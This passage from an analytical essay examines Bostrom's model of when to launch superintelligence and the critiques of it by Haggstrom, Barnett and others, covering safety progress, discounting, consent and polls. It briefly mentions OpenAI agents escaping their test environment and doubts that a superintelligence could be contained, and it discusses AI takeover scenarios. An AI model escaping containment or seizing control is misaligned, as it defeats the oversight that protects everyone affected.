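| Now | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6% | 813 |
| After 28 years | 3% | 697 |
| After 50 years | 0.3% | 429 |
| Never | – | 40 |

Any ban shorter than about 28 years does better here than an immediate launch. A 20-year ban is longer than ideal, but it still adds more than a century to the average person's expected life.

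Missing the best launch date by a few years also makes little difference to life expectancy. In the 20% case, the eight-month wait adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years would reduce that life expectancy by about 2% and lower the risk at launch to 12%. A reader of the online version reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. Even this fairly small concern for future generations lengthened the best wait in the 20% case from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

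### Why fast and slow progress both favor an early launch

The table shows the best waiting time at different initial risks and rates of safety progress. The second column, calculated from the same formula, gives the highest initial risk at which launching immediately is best.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch now if risk is below | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk | Wait at 95% risk | Wait at 99% risk |
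|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. The same reader found the misprint.)

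A short wait removes nearly all the danger if safety progress is very fast, but waiting isn't worth the deaths if progress is very slow. At a 50% risk, for example, progress that removes 1% of the remaining risk each year makes the launch half a percentage point safer after one year. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting loses about 1.25% of people who would otherwise have lived. If progress removes 10% of the risk each year, the first year of waiting makes the launch about five points safer, and the loss from waiting is the same.

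The best wait is longest when safety research reduces the danger at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when research removes between 7% and 8% of the danger each year, and it is zero when research removes less than about 2.3%. The model therefore gives little support for a temporary ban if superintelligence is very dangerous and safety research hardly works, unless the danger is extremely high.

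### What this implies for a permanent ban

The model holds the yearly chance of dying constant, so people who are still alive in 20 years face the same choice as people today. They can launch and expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years, or never launch and expect 40. Never launching is best only if the risk, *p*, never falls below 97.1%.

Steady progress, however slow, eventually takes the risk below that limit. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, it reaches the limit in about 19 years, and the best time to launch is 58 years from now. Even someone nearly certain that a launch today would kill everyone should then prefer a very long ban to a permanent one.

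To defend a permanent ban within this model, supporters of the ban would have to argue that safety research will stall while the risk is still above the limit. That is hard to believe when the limit is 97%, but Bostrom's own extensions to the model can lower the limit a great deal.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same value as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Superintelligence then multiplies the value of a person's future by about 1.8 instead of 35. The launch-or-never limit drops from 97% to 44%, so a permanent ban is best if the risk is 50% and safety research achieves nothing.

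If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, an early launch becomes more attractive again. Bostrom then adds risk aversion, meaning that people value extra years less when they already expect to have many. The next table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time, assuming 10% safety progress a year.

| Version of the model | Launching beats never launching if risk is below | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk |
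|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A better life after launch has a limited effect on how long it pays to wait. Even if life became infinitely better, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be about 3.6 years, since people would want to be sure of reaching that life. If superintelligence only makes lives longer, a higher discount rate lengthens the wait because the extra years lie far in the future. But if it also makes life twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

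Bostrom takes a fairly low level of risk aversion from studies of how people value extra years of life. Someone with this aversion would refuse a coin flip between dying at once and doubling their remaining years, but would accept if the prize were 2.6 times as many years. A person with 40 years left would therefore accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living about 104 more years. Many people would surely refuse. For someone who would accept only for ten times as many years, the launch-or-never limit in the last row would fall from 61% to about 32%.

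With discounting, the best wait can be so long that it hardly differs from a permanent ban. At a 50% risk, a 3% discount rate and 0.1% safety progress a year, the best wait is 142 years if superintelligence only lengthens life, so almost nobody alive today would live to see the launch.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the actual system. Until then, they can work only with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom therefore separates the time needed to build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

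In his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of the pause, while researchers examine the finished system and use it to help with their work. The rate is 25% for the following year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that as the remaining problems get harder. Risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. If AGI already exists and launching it immediately would carry a 50% risk, the best pause in his first scenario is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 26%. If the initial risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

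When the decision-maker can also choose how fast to build AGI, it is often best to hurry. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down before using it widely.

This is nearly the opposite of the Sanders–Casar ban, which would prohibit building superintelligence as well as deploying it. Researchers could study weaker systems under the ban, but could not make the rapid progress Bostrom expects from studying superintelligence itself. If he is right about that progress, an early ban forgoes the most productive period of safety research.

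However, his model assumes that all the danger comes at launch, and that developers can build a dangerous system, keep it contained and experiment on it for months or years without a catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 are a reason to doubt this, and a superintelligence would be much harder to contain.

### Safety tests and falling death rates

A government would also learn more about the danger during a pause. To model this, Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so very dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass.

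The average risk has fallen to 40% by the first test, after about ten weeks. A pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%, so a single test can change the estimate a lot but is not conclusive.

Tests lengthen the average wait in some scenarios and shorten it in others. In the first scenario, the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. The expected wait is 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Bostrom points out that the benefit depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

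Better medicine also makes waiting less harmful, because fewer people die in the meantime. If narrow AI tools and ordinary research halved the death rate during a ban, the best wait in the basic example would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Bostrom considers a more extreme case where the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists but before anyone launches it. In his first scenario, with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. If the death rate doubles instead, the best pause at a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

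Besides reducing the benefits people give up, useful narrow AI would therefore keep more of them alive until a safer launch.

### Would superintelligence deliver such long lives?

Critics have questioned nearly all of the medical assumptions. Readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat so, since he had chosen it as an illustration. He added that it matters less in the later models. With a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the 11.3-year wait by only about three months.

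The results depend little on the assumption that rejuvenation would arrive immediately. If everyone had to wait 20 years after the launch for treatment, the launch-or-never limit would fall only from 97% to 95%, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk would lengthen by about a month or two. Many people would die before treatment arrived, but the survivors would gain so many years that the average would remain very high.

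It matters much more whether superintelligence could deliver such long lives at all. If it added only 20 years, the best wait would rise from eight months to 10.8 years at a 20% risk, and from 9.4 to 19.5 years at a 50% risk. But even a small chance of radical life extension has a large effect. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60 years, the best wait at a 50% risk would be 11.3 years, not much longer than in Bostrom's basic case. A skeptic has to be very confident that radical life extension is impossible, or reject multiplying small chances by enormous lifespans.

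Average life expectancy also doesn't show who would benefit, and some readers doubted that ordinary people would get the treatments. At a 20% risk, launching raises the average even if only 1% of people receive 1,400 years of life and everyone else gains nothing. The other 99% would then be accepting a one-in-five chance of death for the benefit of that 1%. A government could reasonably refuse to launch for that reason, despite the higher average.

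Other readers objected that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people, for example, might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch produced a future as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, in which case a higher chance of losing control would be tolerable.

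One reader complained that Bostrom gives no probability that people will achieve much longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people for later revival, would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but that longevity research has been slow and few people choose preservation. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to pause late, once such AI is available.

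### How fast people die and how fast safety improves

The constant death rate is a more serious problem. It gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the early years. In the model, 2.5% of people die in the first year, while in reality about 0.75% die each year. Over a 9.4-year wait, about 21% of people die in the model, compared with about 7% at today's actual rate.

The best launch date depends on how many people are dying around that time, so the error overstates the harm of waiting. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it is about 1% a year when the choice arises, the same condition for the best date gives a wait of about 8.6 years instead of eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and about 17 years instead of 9.4 when it starts at 50%. This doesn't justify a permanent ban, because most people alive today would still die without superintelligence.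 But it brings the best wait much closer to the decades that some supporters of a ban have in mind.

The rate of safety progress is even harder to defend because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured it. Suppose a government commits to the 9.4-year wait when the initial risk is 50%. If safety research stays on schedule, the average person can expect 910 more years of life. If the research achieves nothing, the figure is 562, less than the 700 from launching immediately. If those are the only two possibilities, the commitment is worthwhile when the chance of staying on schedule is above about 40%.

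A government that checks progress along the way could do better than this, since it could stop waiting if the wait was achieving nothing, or keep waiting if research was slower than expected but still useful. Both are arguments for a ban with regular reviews.

### Who controls the launch?

Bostrom calculates the best date as if someone could choose it, though he acknowledges that nobody can. Companies and governments want different dates, and trying to change the date may have other effects. For example, he thinks a pause could backfire in many ways.

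Control matters especially for his advice to reach AGI quickly, because the advice works only if the developer then pauses. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and a five-year ban would let researchers lower it by 5% a year before anyone built the system. Once the system exists, a 1.3-year pause would bring the rapid safety gains of Bostrom's first scenario. In the basic model, without discounting, the expected remaining years are:

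| | Developers pause for 1.3 years | Developers launch at once |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system now | 1,002 (26% risk) | 700 (50% risk) |
| Build it after a five-year ban | 960 (20% risk) | 762 (39% risk) |

Building the system now is better than waiting if the developers will pause, and worse if they won't. If a pause is equally likely either way, building now is better only when the chance of a pause is above about 59%. That chance could easily be lower with several companies racing. The model's high death rate also exaggerates the benefit of building now, so the real threshold is probably higher than 59%.

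If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom thinks their governments might then agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. He thinks rules that permit a launch once it meets safety standards are better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could write precise enough standards.

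### Haggstrom's critique and Bostrom's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom accepts that a superintelligence with the right aims could probably extend life radically. He objects to what Bostrom counts and to how people may use the results. Bostrom counts only people who exist now, and mostly measures their well-being rather than their preferences. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves that preference out.

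Haggstrom also points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent. In ordinary medicine, the patient decides whether to have a risky operation, but launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. FLI similarly demands strong public support before anyone lifts its proposed ban.

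When another critic made a related complaint online, Bostrom replied that the analysis can inform a choice without determining who should make it. A doctor can likewise calculate a patient's chances and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but the surgery analogy still omits that some patients would be operated on against their will.

Haggstrom guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept a substantial chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey, but he is probably right that many people are far more cautious than Bostrom's formulas assume. He also notes that launching immediately is sometimes best in the model at a 95% risk, but this happens only when safety research achieves almost nothing and nobody discounts the future. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, never launching is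 best at that risk.

He also worries that Bostrom can disown the policy implications while readers act on them. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, or that it will encourage AI executives such as Amodei to go faster. Bostrom does write that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He had planned a second analysis that aimed to minimize existential risk, but put it off because the paper was already long, and says he may never write it.

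Those limits are easy to overlook. "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice to AI companies, and the first half is much easier for them to follow than the second. One reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

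## Deciding whose interests count

Bostrom's timing formula counts the years that people alive today can expect to live, while Binder's rule counts only whether humanity survives. The same numbers can lead to opposite recommendations under the two because they are based on different ethical views.

On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. This excludes almost everyone born long after the launch decision because, as *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains, any choice with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. A launch in 2030 and a launch in 2076 would therefore produce different future people, and neither date would be better or worse for any of them.

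On an impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those who may never be born. On that view, extinction is much worse than 8.3 billion deaths, because it also prevents every later generation.

Suppose a launch today has a catastrophe probability of 20%, safety research lowers it by 5% a year, and the background hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year. Bostrom's formula then favors launching at once, and Binder's favors waiting about 46 years:

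| Launch date | Expected remaining years for the average living person | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 80% |
| After 15 years | 884 | 89% |
| After 46 years | 462 | 94% |
| Never | 40 | 0 in the long run |

Bostrom's model overstates early deaths. A more realistic death rate of 1% a year lengthens the best wait for living people only to about five years, so better data would not close a gap of four decades.

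A person who gives some weight to both views can compromise on a 15-year wait. This achieves about two thirds of the possible gain in humanity's chance of survival, and living people lose a little over a third as much as they would from waiting 46 years. Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one possible caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical view has some influence. Never launching is the worst option in both columns, but only because the example assumes that nothing else would extend lives or reduce the background hazard.

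### Astronomical waste and permanent stagnation

*Astronomical Waste* at first appears to argue for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars, and Bostrom supposes that each could support 10 billion people. If humanity eventually settles them, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. The loss would be about 10^29 lives a second if computers could simulate human minds.

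Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care more about preventing extinction than about hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk would shorten that future by 10 million years on average. He therefore estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

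At that rate, a ten-year ban is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If the calculation counts only deaths among people alive today, whether from delay or extinction, the ban has to lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points. The choice of ethical view changes the required reduction about a millionfold, far more than any dispute over clinical trials or growth rates.

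Yet the impersonal view does not favor a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. He has to include such outcomes because his argument is about the value the future could contain, and a civilization that survives on one planet and never develops further would lose nearly as much of that value as an extinct one. In a 2013 paper he called this "permanent stagnation" and listed it alongside extinction as a type of existential catastrophe.

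Someone with these values can therefore support a ban that lasts for centuries and oppose a permanent one. The objection to a permanent ban holds only if the ban would prevent humanity from ever settling other stars. If people could settle them without superintelligence, only more slowly, the ban would be a delay, and on this view delays matter very little.

Philosophers don't agree on what counts as an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys possible definitions, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. The choice of definition matters for the Sanders–Casar bill. A later Congress could repeal the bill, so passing it would not destroy humanity's potential. But if repeal were unlikely, the expected value of the future could fall sharply as soon as it passed.

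In 2003, Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view and described a tradeoff that his 2026 paper quantifies. If no one alive will live to see humanity settle the stars, he wrote, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease, so preventing it would be important but would not override everything else. If some living people might survive that long, they have an enormous amount to gain, and a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. His 2014 book also associated the person-affecting view with moving quickly, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary.

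### Is the case for delay really utilitarian?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, argues that the usual impersonal case for delay is less impartial than it looks. That case combines Bostrom's conclusion about existential risk with the claim that delay makes AI safer. Barnett objects that other causes of extinction, such as an asteroid, might leave nothing behind, but AIs that wiped out humanity could build their own civilization and spread through the galaxy. If their experiences mattered morally, most of the future's value might survive.

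A utilitarian is supposed to care about welfare wherever it occurs, so Barnett thinks people who call this outcome an existential catastrophe are relying on a preference for the human species. He compares the outcome to each generation dying and being replaced by the next. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But those people also have the most to gain from AI, so he thinks they should want it sooner if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who puts the risk above 50%.

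Critics reply that AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilization would contain no welfare. Barnett answers that many people who favor delay hold theories on which a computer could be conscious. Critics also say that AIs would probably not care about the things that make human lives good. Barnett considers that unproven. He thinks an AI civilization could turn out better or worse than ours, and he would suspend judgment about which.

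Suspending judgment helps his argument less than it seems to. Suppose an AI civilization would be worth 99% as much as a human one. A takeover would then lose only 1% of the future's value, but by Bostrom's calculation, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. The argument succeeds only if an AI civilization is worth at least as much as a human one on average. That is hard to believe of AIs that have just killed everyone and whose aims are wrong by their developers' standards.

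Still, Barnett is right that supporters of delay who appeal to astronomical numbers of future lives need some reason to think those lives would go better under human control, and they often don't give one. They can instead drop the claim to be strict utilitarians and say that they want humanity to continue, which many people would find a perfectly good reason for delay.

Barnett also rejects the impersonal view itself. He argues that if every potential person has significant moral weight, the 8 billion people alive today are negligible by comparison, which he calls a "ghastly moral stance". His objection applies to Bostrom's 2003 calculation, in which living people hardly affect the result, but not to views that give future people some weight and living people more.

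### Who gains most from an early launch

A person-affecting view does not determine a single launch date either, because living people have different interests. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch depends on how likely a person is to die while waiting. The next table shows rough results if launching today carries a 50% risk and safety progress is 10% a year. The last two rows allow for death rates that rise with age.

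| Person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Someone with about 10 years left | 4 months |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 9.4 years |
| Someone aged 31, near the world's median age | A little over 20 years |
| A 20-year-old in a rich country | Nearly 30 years |

Old and sick people are less likely to live to see a later launch, and they also have less to lose from an early one. A catastrophe today would take ten years of life from the person in the top row and more than 60 from the 20-year-old. If everyone voted on the launch date purely out of self-interest, the median person would want to wait about twice as long as Bostrom's average suggests.

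People whose lives are hard now also have less to lose and more to gain from a better world. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but this only partly offsets the gap in remaining years of life. The poor therefore have an interest in an early launch, provided that they would receive the treatments.

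People also care about others. An old woman may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Priority to the worse off and "fair innings"

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position known as prioritarianism. This view is separate from the fact that poor people usually benefit more from the same amount of money. Bostrom imagines a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help him as much as it would help a poor man, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man.

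Since the old, sick and poor gain most from an early launch of superintelligence, Bostrom concludes that giving them priority shortens the optimal delay before launch. This depends on who counts as badly off. An 80-year-old could count as badly off for having few years left, or as well off for having already lived so many.

Bostrom tests the idea that people who have lived longer have weaker claims. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only enough medicine for one of them to live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because the 20-year-old has lived longer. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which makes their claims equal. In rich countries, comparing total lifespans would probably favor an earlier launch of superintelligence, because today's children can expect to live longer in total than most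 of today's old people.

The "fair innings" view, which Bostrom attributes to John Harris (1985) and Alan Williams (1997), favors the young instead. It holds that everyone is entitled to something like a normal lifespan, and that a person who dies before reaching it has been cheated. Bostrom discusses a stricter version he calls the "full cup", in which years beyond about 70 add little value for anyone.

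On the full-cup view, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country will probably reach 70 anyway, so superintelligence could add only a year or two that counts. That person should refuse a launch with more than a few percent risk, compared with a limit of about 96% if all years count equally. If superintelligence also made the 50 years before age 70 twice as good, the limit would rise to about 50%.

Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If sick people that old value their time so highly, healthy ones presumably would too.

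His reply is weaker against the original fair innings view, which is about fairness rather than how much old people enjoy their lives. A person of 80 can value another decade greatly and still have a weaker claim than someone of 20 who may never reach 60. On that view, risking the lives of the young to rescue the old is unfair even if it raises the average.

The people with the shortest lives are children who die young in poor countries. Nearly 5 million children die each year before the age of five, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhea and malaria, which existing medicine can usually prevent or treat. Giving these children priority is a reason to spend more on health care now, but only a weak reason to hurry superintelligence.

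### Would a risky launch sacrifice most people for a few?

Bostrom's formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, as he acknowledges in a footnote. A reader of the online version asked what we would think of the second case. Killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would call it monstrous. The reader argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild civilization, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

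Bostrom denies that his simple model makes a 97% risk acceptable, and he gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. First, selecting people and killing them may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Second, a lottery gives everyone the same chance but very unequal outcomes, which matters to people who value equal outcomes.

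The point about equality is a good one, because in the gamble either everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody profits from anyone else's death. But it doesn't address the reader's other comparison, about future generations.

The reader also pointed out that the problem arises at less extreme risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is optimal in Bostrom's basic model once the risk reaches 32%. Few people would accept the certain death of a third of humanity to give everyone else longer lives. The comparison shows that higher life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, though it doesn't show what risk would be acceptable.

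### Killing and failing to save

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress depends on who is acting. A company that launches superintelligence creates a risk that a government allows by declining to ban it. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which affects how deaths from a launch compare with deaths from delay.

In the earlier estimate for a ten-year delay, the deaths from delay equal the expected deaths from catastrophe when the probability of catastrophe is about 2.2%. That break-even probability falls to 1.1% if killing a person is twice as bad as failing to save one, and to about 0.2% if it is ten times as bad.

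Barnett argues that a ban would harm people, not merely fail to save them. Commenting online as MatthewJBar, he compares a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The patient dies of the disease, but the gunman has surely harmed them. Barnett contrasts such interference with a person's choice not to advance medicine.

Another commenter replied that nobody has a right to the results of research that hasn't happened. We blame a factory whose pollution causes cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. This doesn't fully answer Barnett, because the scientist only gives up their own work, while Barnett is talking about stopping other people from working.

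His analogy fails for a different reason. The surgeon endangers only the patient, who has agreed to the operation, whereas an AI company would endanger everyone. The company is more like a surgeon whose operation might blow up the hospital, and someone who stopped that operation would be protecting the other patients. How far this justifies letting the patient die depends on how likely the explosion is. Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

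The distinction between acting and allowing may also matter less for governments than for individuals. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that a government always chooses between permitting something and forbidding it, so it cannot escape responsibility by doing nothing. If they are right, a government is partly responsible for the deaths that follow from delay if it bans superintelligence, and for any catastrophe if it permits it. An official could then reasonably give deaths from delay and deaths from a catastrophe equal weight, though a company considering whether to launch a superintelligence could not.

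### Imposing a risk without consent

People impose risks of death on one another all the time. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and a plane might crash into a house. Societies accept this without asking everybody, partly because the risks are tiny and most people benefit from these activities.

A superintelligence launch would exceed any ordinary limit on the risk imposed on the public. British safety regulators treat a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as roughly the most an industry should impose on the public, which adds up to 0.4% over 40 years. A launch with a 5% probability of catastrophe would impose more than 12 times that risk on everyone at once. Supporters can reply that the benefits would also be far greater than those of a chemical plant, but people who refuse the benefits would still bear the risk.

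Critics of a ban reply that it would also impose a fate on people who did not choose it. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that everyone will also die if *nobody* builds superintelligence, as people always have. A woman with a disease that only superintelligence could cure has not consented to a ban, and a worldwide treaty would leave her no other country in which to seek a cure. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore rule out both launching superintelligence and banning it.

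The reply shows that consent alone can't decide the question, but the two impositions are not equal. The woman's disease would threaten her even if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence, while a launch would create a new danger. She can also campaign to have the ban lifted, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

These differences support a temporary ban better than a permanent one. Under a permanent ban, people alive today would decide for later generations, who had no vote and may face different odds. Regular reviews of the ban would let each generation decide for itself. They would also make the ban easier to defend to the people who lose most from it.

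### What the polls asked

Most of the evidence about public consent comes from polls commissioned by groups that favor restrictions. FLI surveyed about 2,000 US adults before publishing its statement in October 2025. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

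In January 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. About 60% favored outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

These are large majorities, but FLI's leaders claimed more than their poll showed. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who liked the status quo, which counts people who were undecided or wanted moderate rules as opponents of a race. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that FLI had asked "humanity" whether AI companies' plans were acceptable, but it had polled only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

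The 64% figure is evidence of support for a conditional ban, not a permanent one. People who want to wait until superintelligence is safe may well want it afterward. FLI's announced results also don't show that respondents weighed what they might lose by waiting. Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that a technology should be safe first, and some might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

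Others might become more cautious if the question mentioned future generations. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not think that human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Many more thought it was uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

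A poll about the real tradeoff would have to describe both sides. Respondents could choose between a launch now with a 20% chance of killing everyone and a launch in 15 years with a 9% chance. They would also need to know that about 900 million people would die of all causes during the wait, and that an early launch might save many of them.
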